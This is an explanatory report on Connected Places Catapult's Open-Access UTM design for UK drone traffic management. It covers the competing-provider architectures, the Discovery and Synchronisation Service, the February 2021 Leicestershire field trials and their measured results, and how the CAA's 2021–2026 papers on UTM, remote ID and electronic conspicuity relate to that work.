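# Connected Places Catapult's work on unmanned traffic management for UK drones

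## Why UK drones needed traffic management, and what the Catapult was asked to do

Open-Access UTM is a design for a national drone traffic management system in the United Kingdom. UTM, or unmanned traffic management, refers to digital services that plan, authorise and monitor drone flights and keep them apart from other aircraft. Connected Places Catapult, a publicly backed innovation centre, developed the design with industry partners and funding from the Department for Transport (DfT). The programme began with a commission in 2018 and ended with live flights in February 2021 and a final report that April. It did not produce an operational service. Five years later, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, was still developing the rules. In May 2026 it opened a consultation on policy and regulatory requirements for UTM services (CAA, 2026).

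### The organisations involved

Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funds centres called Catapults to bring new technology into use faster. There were nine in 2019, according to the CAA's *A Unified Approach to the Introduction of UAS Traffic Management* (2019), better known as CAP 1868. (UAS means unmanned aircraft system, the drone together with the equipment that controls it.) The Transport Systems Catapult became Connected Places Catapult in April 2019, when it merged with another Catapult. In *The UK’s innovation accelerator*, it describes itself as working on transport, the built environment, cities and local growth. Much of that work is helping firms with a working technology find paying customers. In *8,468 jobs and £698m investment linked to innovation support* (2026), it counted 336 businesses supported and 67 demonstrations and trials for 2025/26. It has no regulatory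 powers, so it could only propose designs for managing drones.

DfT sets aviation policy and commissioned the programme. The CAA oversees safety and decides the design of UK airspace. Under the Transport Act 2000 it must put a high standard of safety first, but also satisfy the requirements of operators and owners of "all classes of aircraft". The CAA takes that phrase to include drones, so its airspace strategy has to provide for them.

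NATS is an air navigation service provider (ANSP), an organisation that supplies air traffic services to conventional aviation. The UK has an open market for ANSPs, but NATS is the only one licensed to provide en-route services. In 2018 it formed a partnership with Altitude Angel, a British UTM software company, and by late 2019 it hoped to run a central UTM service for the UK, closely tied to the existing air traffic system. The Catapult's design combined competing providers with some shared central functions, so the choice of who would run those functions had commercial consequences from the start.

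### Flying out of sight

Most UK drone flights stay within the remote pilot's visual line of sight (VLOS). The pilot watches the aircraft and the sky around it and steers clear of obstacles and other traffic, a method known as "see and avoid". This works for surveying a field or inspecting a roof, but it fails when the drone flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), such as along thirty kilometres of road, because the pilot can no longer see what is coming towards it.

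UK rules did not forbid BVLOS flight, but Connected Places Catapult's *Implementing an Open-Access UTM Framework for the UK* (2021) explains that operators had to take extra measures, such as arranging a Temporary Danger Area. This is a block of airspace set aside for a limited period so that the drone is unlikely to meet other aircraft. Each area keeps out other users, including general aviation (broadly, private and leisure flying), and requires a request to the CAA. The regulator can handle such requests for occasional flights, but a delivery company flying over the same towns every day would tie up both the airspace and the regulator's staff.

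The CAA had come to a similar view. Between March and May 2019 it ran a call for evidence on electronic conspicuity, technology that signals an aircraft's identity and position to others. It concluded that continued segregation was unsustainable and that drones, which cannot see and avoid other aircraft, needed a way to detect and avoid them.

Height limits only partly separated drones from other aircraft. Small drones had to stay below 400 ft unless the CAA permitted otherwise, while leisure pilots flying by sight generally had to stay above 500 ft. But those pilots come lower to take off and land, and military aircraft routinely fly below 500 ft. Small drones were also exempt from the entry requirements for controlled airspace, which can reach down to the ground around airports. They had to observe separate Flight Restriction Zones instead. The CAA found that no single airspace structure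 both applied to drones and served the aim of integrating them.

The urgency of traffic management depended on forecasts. The Catapult cited a prediction that unmanned flights would outnumber manned ones by several orders of magnitude within a decade. The CAA agreed that projections showed steep growth, but noted that they varied and that nobody knew the extent of new traffic below 400 ft.

### What a traffic management service does

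NASA popularised the idea of UTM through its research on low-altitude flight, and the European Union calls its equivalent U-space. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, defines UTM as one aspect of air traffic management. The CAA's *Developing a Regulatory Vision for UK UTM* (2021) credits the Catapult with a looser definition of UTM as a system for integrating drones into airspace, including airspace that other aircraft use. If UTM is defined as part of air traffic management, policies made for air traffic management might also apply to it, possibly including the use of a single licensed en-route provider. The CAA raised this problem in 2021 and listed it for further analysis.

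A drone operator would deal with a UTM service provider (UTMSP). Before take-off the operator draws up a plan in the provider's software, which checks it against registration records, airspace restrictions, weather and terrain. In the next step, strategic deconfliction, the provider compares the volume of airspace and the time that the flight needs with the plans of other flights, and the operator changes the plan if it overlaps with another. During the flight the provider compares the drone's reported position with its plan and alerts the pilot, and others nearby if necessary, if the drone strays. It also passes on any dynamic restriction, a temporary limit on drone flight in a small area, such as the police might want around an incident. After the drone lands, the provider stores the record of the flight. Air traffic control for manned aircraft needs a lot of human input, but the CAA expected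 designers to build UTM around automation from the start because so many drones would rely on it.

Drones using UTM still need detect and avoid, the ability to sense another aircraft and keep clear of it, because a UTM provider can only plan around traffic it knows about. It may not know about a glider with no transmitter or a drone whose owner ignores the system. The CAA accepted that UTM would not solve the problem of "bad actors", though it could help security staff screen out cooperative drones and concentrate on the rest. In December 2021 the CAA still expected the more complex BVLOS operations to need segregated airspace until both regulation and technology had developed further.

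### From concept to trial

In 2016 DfT led a working group with the CAA, NATS, two catapults and the satellite company Inmarsat, which made a first attempt at a UTM architecture. Two years later DfT commissioned the Transport Systems Catapult to explore how an "open access" system would operate and its technical requirements. The Catapult then sought an air navigation service provider to advise on the architecture and its messages under a six-month contract, with bids due by 28 September (Transport Systems Catapult, 2018). It issued another tender for UTM providers to work together on a simulation in which several of them would serve drones at once.

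This first year of work led to *Towards a UTM System for the UK*, which the Catapult released around the start of October 2019 to give companies, government and the regulator a concept to discuss. In the passages reproduced in Unmanned Airspace's *UK outlines its vision for a national UTM system*, the partners made openness the main principle. Many businesses and public bodies could join and exchange data, which the partners hoped would encourage new services. UTM providers would plan and deconflict drone flights, check operators' credentials and keep records. Air traffic providers would continue to monitor manned aircraft and would grant drones permission to enter Flight Restriction Zones.

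DfT then funded a continuation through 2019–20 to bring more stakeholders into the consensus, pursue research questions from the first year and develop a roadmap. Connected Places Catapult's *Enabling UTM in the UK* (2020), published that May, covers individual services and data standards in much more detail, and compares two ways of dividing functions between a shared central component and the providers. The Catapult meant the report to inform readers about the research "rather than to present a blueprint for a UTM system". This caution was justified because the regulatory system did not yet cover UTM providers and drones did not have their own rules of the air. Such rules would shorten the time that systems need to agree on new routes when two flights conflict.

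According to Altitude Angel (2020), the nine-month trial phase began in July 2020, again with DfT funding. Connected Places Catapult's *Research project to open pathway to commercial drone operations in the UK* set out a plan to build the main services, evaluate them in simulation and then test them in the field. *Implementing an Open-Access UTM Framework for the UK*, published in April 2021, described the trials and made recommendations for policy, regulation and industry. The Catapult described a "chicken and egg" problem in which technology, standards and regulation each depended on progress in the others. It argued that government and the CAA should act next, because the programme had shown that the initial technology and standards were feasible. It also wanted the results to feed into the Future Flight Challenge, a £125 million government programme for new aviation systems.

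The partners changed during the work. The table draws on Connected Places Catapult's *New report points way to shared airspace between drones and traditional aircraft* for the first two phases and on the 2021 report for the trials.

| Partner | Concept, 2018–19 | Framework, 2019–20 | Trials, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude Angel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ANRA Technologies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NATS | Yes | Yes | No |
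| Thales | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cranfield University | Yes | No | No |
| Satellite Applications Catapult | Yes | No | No |
| Snowflake Software | No | Yes | No |
| AiRXOS (GE Aviation) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Collins Aerospace | No | No | Yes |
| Wing (Alphabet) | No | No | Yes |
| SkyLift | No | No | Yes |

NATS helped with the design but does not appear among the trial partners. UAS Vision's *Implementing Open-Access UTM Framework for the UK* names it as a partner in the three-year project as a whole, not specifically in the trials. The trials also did not explore the interface with air traffic control, so they offer no evidence on the part of the system in which NATS had the largest stake.

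In the trial phase, Altitude Angel, ANRA, Collins and AiRXOS acted as UTM providers, and Altitude Angel concentrated on the regulatory framework. SkyLift was the drone operator. The CAA had supported the design work, and its Innovation Hub, which deals with new aviation technology, gave the Catapult guidance. The CAA joined planning discussions for the trials but connected none of its own systems. Wing, the drone delivery company, ran a stand-in for the national registration service. It also issued the digital tokens that authorised providers to take part, without a CAA approval process.

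### The limits of the first system

In 2020 the Catapult limited the initial system to flights below 400 ft by drones of less than 20 kg, all of them electronically conspicuous. Traffic services would be digital and automated, and would have to handle emergencies as well as normal flights. The system would need no new classes of airspace. A second level would add heavier drones and higher flights, and a third would mix manned and unmanned aircraft. The eventual goal was a single integrated traffic system.

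By April 2021 the Connected Places Catapult had replaced the weight limit with a scope defined by the Open and Specific categories. These come from risk-based rules that took effect in the UK at the end of 2020. The Open category covers low-risk flights, which need no CAA authorisation as long as the drone weighs less than 25 kg, stays in the pilot's sight and flies below about 400 ft, among other conditions. Flights that break those limits generally fall into the Specific category, where the operator has to assess the risks and obtain CAA authorisation. Most BVLOS flights are in this category. The Certified category, for operations with risks comparable to those of manned aviation, remained outside the scope. The 400 ft ceiling stayed the same, but the system could now include drones heavier than 20 kg.

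The Catapult acknowledged that, despite the promise of no new airspace classes, people who fly manned aircraft below 400 ft would have to adjust. In 2021 it added that this would probably mean taking part in UTM and adopting electronic conspicuity. The CAA thought in 2019 that the law would have to change to create a new airspace structure, to require minimum equipment on manned and unmanned aircraft, or to do both. The CAA's view is compatible with the promise because a structure such as a Flight Restriction Zone is not an airspace class.

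### The regulator's starting position

The CAA's Innovation Hub wrote CAP 1868, which came out in December 2019, between the Catapult's first and second reports. The Hub addressed its fifteen recommendations mainly to the CAA and government. It mainly argued for a "unified" approach, saying that continuing to manage manned and unmanned traffic separately would harm both safety and efficiency. It also saw a lack of strategic leadership on UTM in the UK, and a risk that the CAA would not have the knowledge or staff to assure safe integration.

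The CAA viewed the Catapult's work favourably. The Hub thought the first year's greatest achievement was arguably the partners' agreement on principles, an outline architecture, roles and message protocols. It recommended that the CAA accept and publicise the principles as the foundation for all UTM development in the UK. It also recommended using the framework as baseline guidelines, then confirming or modifying them through tests in the CAA's regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for trying out things that existing rules do not fit) and in other national programmes.

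This was one team's advice to its own organisation, not a regulatory decision, and the Hub wanted caveats attached until DfT and the CAA had settled the outstanding policy questions. Nobody had decided who should have priority when, for example, a drone and a manned aircraft meet while both are on life-saving flights, or whether local authorities or UTM providers could ever exercise authority over airspace. DfT and the CAA had also yet to choose between a monopoly, a competitive market and a mixture of the two, and the Hub left that choice to a joint policy group. The Catapult's framework, however, already assumed that several providers would serve the same airspace.

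## How competing providers share flight plans, and the CAA's position on that design

A traffic management provider knows its own customers' flight plans. When two providers serve the same town, they must exchange these plans to keep their customers' drones clear of each other. Connected Places Catapult compared the market it wanted to the mobile phone market, where customers choose a network on price and service but can still call people on other networks.

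### Two ways to divide the work

Connected Places Catapult's 2020 report describes two architectures. Both include an Open UTM Service, a shared component that service providers would run and the CAA would use to access the system. It would pass on registration data and hold the Flight Noticeboard, a store of planned, active and finished flights. The architectures differ in how much else goes through the Open UTM Service.

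In the semi-federated version, a provider submits each flight plan to the Open UTM Service, which searches the noticeboard for conflicts and approves or rejects the plan. The police would also send their airspace restrictions to the service, and requests to fly near an airport would go through it. In the federated version, providers resolve conflicts directly with each other, and the police and fire services become customers of a provider.

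| Function | Semi-federated | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and credential checks | Open UTM Service | Open UTM Service |
| Flight Noticeboard | Open UTM Service | Open UTM Service |
| Finding other providers' flights | Open UTM Service | Shared index run by any service provider |
| Strategic deconfliction | Open UTM Service and providers | Providers |
| Dynamic restrictions | Open UTM Service | Providers |
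| Link to air traffic control | Open UTM Service | Providers or separate interface companies |
| Flight planning and monitoring | Providers | Providers |

The Catapult thought the federated version's main advantage was that it needs fewer kinds of interface. The semi-federated version requires standards for messages between providers, between providers and the Open UTM Service, and between providers and air traffic control. If nearly all operational messages pass between providers, most of the standards work concerns one interface. There can still be many connections. Ten providers can form 45 pairs, so each provider needs a way to contact only those with flights nearby.

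Federation also reduces a conflict of interest. A company running the Open UTM Service might have access to the noticeboard, and so to its competitors' traffic. The Catapult suggested that the CAA might therefore want a different organisation to run the index that providers use to find each other. The drawback is that the index and the noticeboard would then have to stay synchronised.

Small airfields are the best argument for keeping part of the system central. In a federated system, providers would deal with airports directly and could eventually sell them tailored services. But the Catapult warned that full federation from the start would leave airfields without an easy way to take part. It allowed for a shared interface that would offer all airfields a basic service, citing NATS's Airspace User Portal as an example.

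The CAA could oversee traffic in either version because both keep the noticeboard. In the federated version, however, it would rely on providers to copy their accepted plans there. In 2021, after the trials, the Catapult still recommended gathering more evidence on how far to federate the services.

### The shared index

The federated design depends on the Discovery and Synchronisation Service (DSS), an index of which provider holds information about a given piece of airspace. The details of each flight stay with the provider that manages it, which registers a reference to the flight in the DSS. Other providers find the reference and request the details directly from the provider that registered it. They can also subscribe to an area to be notified of changes.

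A single index would be a single point of failure, so the Catapult proposed a pool of synchronised copies. A provider could use any copy and switch to another if one failed. The Catapult recommended one pool for the whole UK, since regional pools would complicate flights across their boundaries and bring no benefit. It also recommended that UTM providers or other organisations host the copies, although in the trials the Open UTM Service hosted the DSS. Hosts could charge competitors for access or use a copy only for their own customers.

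The software came from InterUSS, an open-source project of the Linux Foundation. For flight plans and restrictions, it followed a draft from the standards body ASTM International, *Standard Specification for UAS Service Supplier Interoperability* (working number WK63418), which ASTM later published as F3548-21.

### One flight, step by step

Before providers can compare two flights, they have to agree on how much airspace each one occupies. The Catapult's 2020 design places three volumes inside one another:

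- The **flight geography** is where the operator plans to fly.
- The **conformance volume** adds a buffer. A drone that leaves it is off plan, and its operator must act at once.
- The **protected volume** adds a second buffer. Providers use this outer volume to decide whether two plans conflict.

In this invented example, provider P has already accepted a survey of a solar farm, and a customer of provider Q wants to fly a delivery past it. Both flights are BVLOS. Positions are in metres from a local reference point, though a real system would use latitude and longitude. Each buffer is 20 m, and the example leaves out the delivery's take-off and landing.

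| Volume | East | North | Height | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: flight geography | 1,000–1,400 | 200–600 | 0–80 | 10:00–10:30 |
| Survey: conformance | 980–1,420 | 180–620 | 0–100 | 10:00–10:30 |
| Survey: protected | 960–1,440 | 160–640 | 0–120 | 10:00–10:30 |
| Delivery: flight geography | 100–3,100 | 660–700 | 60–80 | 10:10–10:16 |
| Delivery: conformance | 80–3,120 | 640–720 | 40–100 | 10:10–10:16 |
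| Delivery: protected | 60–3,140 | 620–740 | 20–120 | 10:10–10:16 |

1. The delivery operator draws the route in Q's planning software, which adds the two buffers.
2. Q checks the operator's registration through the Open UTM Service. It also checks the plan against airspace information, weather, terrain, insurance and current restrictions.
3. Q asks the DSS which providers have flights in that airspace at that time. The DSS returns a reference to P's survey.
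4. Q requests the survey's volume and times from P.
5. Q compares the protected volumes. They conflict only if they overlap in all four dimensions, meaning that in each one, both ranges start before the other ends. These two overlap in a strip between 620 m and 640 m north, even though the flight geographies are 60 m apart.
6. Q rejects the plan. The operator moves the route 30 m north, so that its protected volume starts at 650 m and clears the survey. Waiting until 10:30 would also have worked.
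7. Q registers the new plan with the DSS, which verifies that Q has taken the survey into account. Q copies the plan to the Flight Noticeboard, and P receives notice if it subscribes to the area.
8. The operator activates the plan shortly before take-off. Q can still refuse at this point.
9. During the flight, Q compares the drone's position with the conformance volume, which now starts at 670 m north. If a gust blows the drone to 665 m, Q alerts the operator, asks the DSS which other providers are affected and warns P.

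In the semi-federated version, the Open UTM Service would carry out steps 3 to 5. In the Catapult's 2020 account of the federated version, Q would send its plan to P, which would approve or reject it. In the 2021 account, based on the ASTM draft, the DSS verifies that Q considered P's flight, so Q makes the comparison itself.

This check matters most when two providers act at the same time. Suppose P and Q both query the DSS at 09:40, before either has registered a flight, and both find the airspace empty. If P registers first, Q's registration should fail because Q has not considered the survey. Q then has to query again and compare the plans. The Catapult called the DSS the "final arbiter" of such simultaneous changes, but it checks only whether a provider is working from current information and does not prioritise one flight over another.

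### Weak points in the design

In the example, the survey keeps its airspace because its operator booked first, which is tolerable when an alternative is 30 m away. The Catapult accepted that this first-reserved rule would not work in some places and at some times, and asked for a policy on fair access. The project did not address priority between flights, and the ASTM draft left much of the detail to regulators. The Catapult expected that denser traffic might require providers to negotiate routes, which would need new services.

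First-reserved booking also gives operators a reason to reserve more airspace than they need. The ASTM draft let an operator describe a flight precisely, as a chain of small volumes with short time slots, or as one block from the ground to the flight's maximum height for the whole operation. A single block is simple and harmless in empty airspace, but in busy airspace it shuts out other flights while the drone occupies only a small part of it. The Catapult listed overly large and unused reservations as a possible abuse of the system, but did not propose limiting their size or charging for them.

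In the trials, providers also handled conflicts and alerts differently, even though they all followed the standard. The Catapult concluded that one provider might refuse a plan that another would accept. In the invented delivery, for example, if Q added only 5 m at each stage, the original protected volume would start at 650 m north and the plan would pass. The outcome also depends on the type of flight, because the draft allowed a BVLOS flight to cross a volume reserved for a VLOS flight, whose pilot was expected to move away. A survey flown within sight would therefore not have blocked the delivery.

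The Catapult did not think such differences were necessarily harmful, but they could let operators choose the most permissive provider. To address this, it proposed a "regulatory overlay" of national rules on top of the international standard. The rules would specify which overlaps to allow, how to share congested airspace and how much safety credit an operator could claim for deconfliction.

To compare flight plans, competing providers have to show each other where their customers fly. The Catapult noted that the network protected personal data but not commercially sensitive information such as routes and launch points, from which a delivery company's competitors could learn a lot. Hiding this information would make it harder to plan around other flights, and the Catapult left the balance between confidentiality and planning for further research.

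### What the CAA has decided

In its December 2021 call for insights, *Developing a Regulatory Vision for UK UTM*, the CAA wrote that the Catapult's assumptions about participants and services "largely correlate with other international frameworks". The CAA was agreeing about who takes part and what they do, and it did not choose an architecture. The paper's example mixed the two versions. A provider sent a flight plan to other local providers, which confirmed that there were no conflicts, but the police issued a restriction through a "central UTM service".

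The CAA published two further papers for consultation in May 2026. Its *UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Policy Concept* (CAP 3272, 2026) leaves the choice between central, federated and other models for later. The CAA wrote the policy to fit all of them and asked respondents whether they would support a single provider or several. It also cautioned that the benefits of federation for competition and choice would depend on how the market worked in practice.

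In the second paper, *UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Concept of Operations* (2026), or CAP 3273, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) anticipates a federated model in which a DSS connects multiple providers. Its reasons are competition, innovation and avoiding dependence on one supplier. But the CAA describes the paper as current thinking, not a regulatory document.

In July, with the consultation open until 28 August, the CAA published the plan for its wider airspace programme. The plan, *Concept of Operations* (2026), or CAP 3269, again describes a decentralised system in which several providers coordinate through a DSS. The CAA calls the plan the programme's authoritative reference, but labels its architecture diagram illustrative and "not prescriptive". Across the three papers, the CAA plans around federation while keeping the option of a different design.

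The flight approval process in CAP 3273 is similar to the Catapult's. In both, a provider would have to coordinate with air traffic control before authorising a flight in controlled airspace. The CAA would phase in the services as traffic grows. Where a few operators fly close to structures such as railway lines, they could coordinate among themselves. Once their flights start to overlap, providers would authorise flight plans and resolve conflicts between them. In heavy traffic, providers would also help to separate drones in the air. The CAA has not yet defined these traffic levels.

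These similarities do not show that the Catapult influenced the 2026 papers. CAP 3272 does not mention the Catapult, and CAP 3269's 29-entry literature list includes none of its work. The DSS comes from ASTM's standards, which the CAA could have consulted directly.

### The central part that remains

The CAA's federated model in CAP 3273 still has a hub, a Common Information Service Provider (CISP), which connects UTM providers with air traffic control in controlled airspace and supplies everyone with the same assured data. This avoids separate arrangements between every pair of organisations. Five UTM providers connecting directly to twenty air traffic units would need 100 links, but with a hub they would need 25.

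The CISP would distribute airspace data and link drones to conventional traffic, which is part of the job the Catapult gave to the Open UTM Service. Providers would still discover one another through the DSS, and operator checks would use the CAA's registration system. The Catapult suggested a similar split, with the index separate from the central service. A common link to air traffic control could also help the small airfields the Catapult worried about.

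The CAA has not settled who would run the CISP or how. In CAP 3273, it calls the CISP's role a working assumption and says its architecture and governance are still under discussion. In CAP 3272, it notes that there is no global definition of common information services. It expects the arrangement to be harder to organise in uncontrolled airspace, where several air traffic providers may operate and no single one is in charge.

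### Safety credit and fair access

Sharing flight plans may help a BVLOS operator's safety case less than the design suggests. Under CAP 3273, UTM services can lower a flight's air risk rating only if they reduce encounters with manned aircraft. The exchange between UTM providers mainly prevents encounters between drones, which the rating excludes. But a table in the same paper lists deconflicting BVLOS drones among the measures against air risk, so the CAA's position is not entirely consistent.

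The ASTM standard has the same limitation. In CAP 3272 the CAA describes F3548-21 as a widely used baseline for interoperability. But it says the standard addresses only ground risk, the danger to people below, and needs careful interpretation before anyone applies it to air risk. ASTM and other standards bodies are working on an air risk standard. The CAA does not intend to prescribe which standards providers use, as long as they meet UK requirements. Competing providers would still have to agree on a common protocol before they could exchange plans.

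The CAA has adopted the Catapult's aim of fairness but has not resolved the problem of achieving it. CAP 3272 would require providers to have procedures for allocating airspace, give all users fair access regardless of size or economic power, apply rules consistently and explain how users can seek redress. It does not specify whether the first booking takes priority, how large a reservation may be or who gives way when two operators want the same route. If each provider answered those questions in its own procedures, the inconsistent decisions seen in the trials could continue.

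## What the field trials of February 2021 tested and measured

The trials mainly aimed to test whether competing providers' systems could work together while drones were in the air. Connected Places Catapult and its partners agreed to build six services: registration checks, strategic deconfliction, monitoring and alerting, in-flight replanning, dynamic restrictions and network remote ID. Network remote ID identifies a drone through data its provider shares over the internet.

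### From simulation to live flights

The partners developed the software in short cycles and tested their systems against each other online. In November 2020 all the providers took part in a virtual demonstration of three scenarios, which together used every service. The live flights took place at the end of February 2021 at a Leicestershire site used by SkyLift. Wing hosted the shared services, including the DSS index.

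SkyLift flew DJI F550s, which are six-rotor drones. Its ground control software passed each drone's position to the provider's system through MAVLink, a standard protocol for drone messages. Each crew had a pilot, who kept the drone in sight and was responsible for safety, and a "pilot buddy", who watched the ground control screen and the provider's screen.

Covid restrictions limited the people on site to a small SkyLift crew and a few Catapult staff. The providers supported the flights through a Zoom call, which also connected the crews to the test director. The Catapult thought remote support made the trials more realistic, since a commercial operator would not normally have its provider's staff beside it. But the pilots had trained on the providers' platforms and rehearsed the scenarios, and a delivery company could not expect every provider to be on a call during an ordinary flight.

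### The three scenarios

In scenario A, a team inspecting a farm by drone needs a spare part and orders one for delivery by another drone. The police have restricted the airspace around a helicopter that is monitoring traffic at roadworks. The delivery operator's direct route crosses the restricted airspace, so the operator plans a detour through the inspection area. The draft standard allowed this because the inspection pilot was flying within sight. The inspection pilot receives a notification and moves away.

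Scenario B starts with a recreational flyer in a park. The fire service sends a drone to assess a possible fire nearby, and the flyer receives a notification and begins to land. While landing, the flyer's drone briefly leaves its planned area, which alerts the fire service's provider. The fire service uses network remote ID to identify the flyer. It then restricts the airspace around the fire, and a news organisation plans its flight around the restriction. A second restriction clears airspace for an air ambulance.

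In scenario C, one drone inspects a wind farm, another inspects power lines along a railway and a third delivers a defibrillator. An employee sees an unfamiliar drone and phones headquarters, where a dispatcher checks its purpose through remote ID. A gust then blows all three drones out of their planned volumes of airspace. The railway operator loses control of its drone but still receives its position, and declares a contingency, a predefined emergency action. The drone returns to base through the other flights' airspace. The wind farm pilot moves their drone out of the way, and the delivery operator replans its flight.

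The partners also tried two ways of issuing restrictions. Wing issued them from the central service, while ANRA and AiRXOS issued them as separate providers on behalf of simulated public authorities. The receiving providers did not have to do anything differently, because the index directed them to the right source in both cases. The UK can therefore decide on policy grounds whether to have one issuer or several.

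It is harder to tell what each company did. The Catapult's breakdown by company covers ANRA, Altitude Angel, Collins and Wing, which all displayed restrictions in the fire scenario. It leaves out AiRXOS, although the Catapult says elsewhere that AiRXOS issued restrictions.

### What the Catapult measured

The Catapult published one set of figures for each scenario, with no repeated runs. The distances below are the sums of its figures for individual flights.

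| Measure | A: delivery | B: fire response | C: wind farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Plans submitted | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Plans rejected | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plans accepted | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Non-conforming flights (outside their planned volume) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Time to replan | 34 s | n/a | 50 s |
| Time for a remote ID query | n/a | 24 s | 46 s |
| Combined distance flown | 2.0 km | about 1.4 km | about 1.3 km |
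| Duration | 8 min 26 s | about 14 min | about 13 min |

The accepted and rejected plans do not add up to the number submitted. The Catapult counted restrictions as operations, which may explain the difference. In scenario A, two accepted plans, one rejected plan and one police restriction make up the four submissions. In scenario B, adding the two restrictions in the script gives six, but the Catapult reports seven submissions. The script for scenario C has no restrictions, and the Catapult reports five submissions in one place and four in another. The second figure matches the number of accepted plans.

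There were only two rejections. In scenario A, the delivery plan crossed the police restriction, not another flight. The cause in scenario B is unclear, because the Catapult says it tried both a conflict and incorrect registration details there. Where flights overlapped in the scripts, the pilots mostly received a notification and moved. The Catapult says the trials demonstrated the rejection of a plan that overlaps another flight, but its figures contain no clear example of one provider rejecting a plan because of a competitor's flight.

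The replanning times were short partly because the operators already had an alternative route. Even so, a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 500 m in 50 seconds, farther than either of the simulated BVLOS flights in scenario C. Replanning was manual, and the Catapult wanted to make it easier and faster, which it expected to require closer links between the providers' systems and the software that operators use to control their drones.

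Some other figures are hard to interpret. In the script for C, all three drones leave their volumes, but the Catapult recorded only one non-conforming flight. It also reported a deconfliction rate of 0.66 for priority operations in B and C, although the project did not address priority between flights.

### How far the results go

The trials showed that software from different companies could exchange flight data and restrictions through open interfaces, using positions from real drones. They also showed that providers could reject a plan that entered restricted airspace and alert others when a drone left its planned volume. These results were useful evidence for a draft standard. At a webinar on the results in June 2021, ANRA's chief architect said the draft had proved effective in connecting providers. *UK CAA to redefine lower airspace architecture* (Beechener, 2021) reports that the architect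 also saw a need for national rules on data sharing, conflicts and notifications.

No flight depended on the system for its safety. All the drones stayed within their pilots' sight, and the partners only simulated flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The scenarios represented helicopters only as airspace restrictions. The registration service was a mock-up, and the partners did not connect air traffic control or outside suppliers of weather and surveillance data. The trials therefore could not show how providers would deal with manned aircraft, which are the main obstacle to routine BVLOS flight.

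The trials were also too small to test the system under load. Eight flights covered less than 5 km in about 35 minutes, and the busiest scenario involved 14 messages. The Catapult did not report testing what happens when a provider or the index fails. It did not measure how close the drones came to each other or estimate how much the services reduced collision risk.

The Catapult called the trials a "world first" because several providers had served several drone flights in a real environment, with all support provided remotely. The claim appears to depend on the remote support. NASA's UTM flight trials began in 2015, and the Catapult took some of its metrics from a 2018 NASA paper on a national campaign of UTM tests. It also cited NASA's 2019 flight tests in Texas. It did not compare its trials with any of these, so it gave no evidence that remote support was new. The remote working was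 largely a result of Covid restrictions and adds little to the technical finding.

### Network remote ID and the CAA's response

During the trials, anyone with a smartphone or another connected device could look up a drone's identity, position, direction and speed. The Catapult said this proved the technology worked, and recommended that the regulator consider network remote ID as an acceptable form of electronic conspicuity.

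The evidence for this was weak. In the scenarios, people on the ground used remote ID to find out whose drone they were looking at. Electronic conspicuity also has to help aircraft avoid each other, but no manned aircraft took part. The query times of 24 and 46 seconds add little evidence, because the Catapult did not separate the time a person spent searching from the network delay. It also did not report how old the position data was when it arrived, and it left open how to verify that someone asking for private details was from a public authority.

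The CAA now describes Remote ID and electronic conspicuity as "distinct systems for different purposes" (*Remote ID in the UK*, 2025). Remote ID helps the authorities and the public identify drones, while electronic conspicuity is for other aircraft and air traffic control.

The first legal requirements are for direct remote ID, which a drone broadcasts to nearby devices over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth without an internet connection. According to the CAA's *Remote ID (RID)*, these requirements took effect for several classes of drone on 1 January 2026 and will extend to many others, including older drones with cameras, in 2028. The CAA regards direct remote ID as an interim solution and in the long term prefers hybrid remote ID, which combines the local broadcast with the network version that the Catapult tried.

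Network remote ID therefore still has a future in the UK, but mainly for identification and law enforcement. In May 2026 the government committed nearly £20.5 million to a hybrid system, which it described as a numberplate system that would help police prosecute illegal users (*Nearly £50 million government backing to power up drone and flying taxi*, 2026). In November it backed a trial worth nearly £2 million in which London police will test equipment that detects these "numberplates" from greater distances (Ingham, *Government backs nearly £2m trial to help police detect drone numberplates*, 2026).

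The CAA has chosen radio signals between aircraft for electronic conspicuity. In 2025 the CAA and the communications regulator Ofcom made the 978 MHz frequency available for drones to transmit on (CAA, 2025). The CAA's *Consultation on a Proposed Electronic Conspicuity Mandate in the UK* (2026) proposes requiring BVLOS drones to use it for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. They would also have to receive ADS-B signals on both 978 MHz and 1090 MHz, the frequency for crewed aircraft. Drones flying within sight would be exempt.

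The proposal does not mention remote ID, but it would let operators use other means of compliance if they could show, case by case, that these achieved the same safety outcome. An operator relying on network remote ID would need much stronger evidence than the Leicestershire trials provide. The consultation closed on 22 September 2026, and the requirement is not yet law. An updated concept for electronic conspicuity is due in late 2026 or early 2027, according to *Mandatory Electronic Conspicuity Inbound for UK GA* (Bailey, 2026). The CAA also plans to consider remote ID in future versions of its wider airspace concept (*Airspace Architecture for Future Operations*, 2026).

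### Later trials

The available accounts of later UK trials contain no clear example of a project, in the Future Flight Challenge or elsewhere, that started from the framework.

The closest project is RISE, which the Challenge funded and which held field trials at Cranfield Airport in November 2021. It connected a drone's ground control station, a UTM provider and an air traffic control interface, as described in sUAS News' *Project RISE successfully increases automation of drone flight approvals* (2021). Controllers could see flight plans and drone positions without constant radio contact with the pilots. This filled a gap left by the Catapult's trials, but RISE linked only one UTM provider, Dronecloud, and so did not test exchanges between competing providers. Dronecloud's head mentioned Open-Access UTM only as one of the frameworks the partners were preparing their software for, along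 with the EU's U-space.

The Challenge as a whole progressed more slowly than its leaders had hoped. At the June 2021 webinar, its director predicted that drones and manned aircraft would share airspace "in some form" by 2023–24. Five years later, an official evaluation found regulatory delays and infrastructure gaps, according to sUAS News' *Britain's Future Flight revolution stalled by red tape* (2026). In July 2026 the CAA still described separate airspace as the normal arrangement for BVLOS flights. Its testing in 2025–26 included projects with Amazon, Wing and four other organisations in temporary reserved areas, according to the CAA's *CAP 3266 Test & Evaluation Annual Report 2025-2026*.

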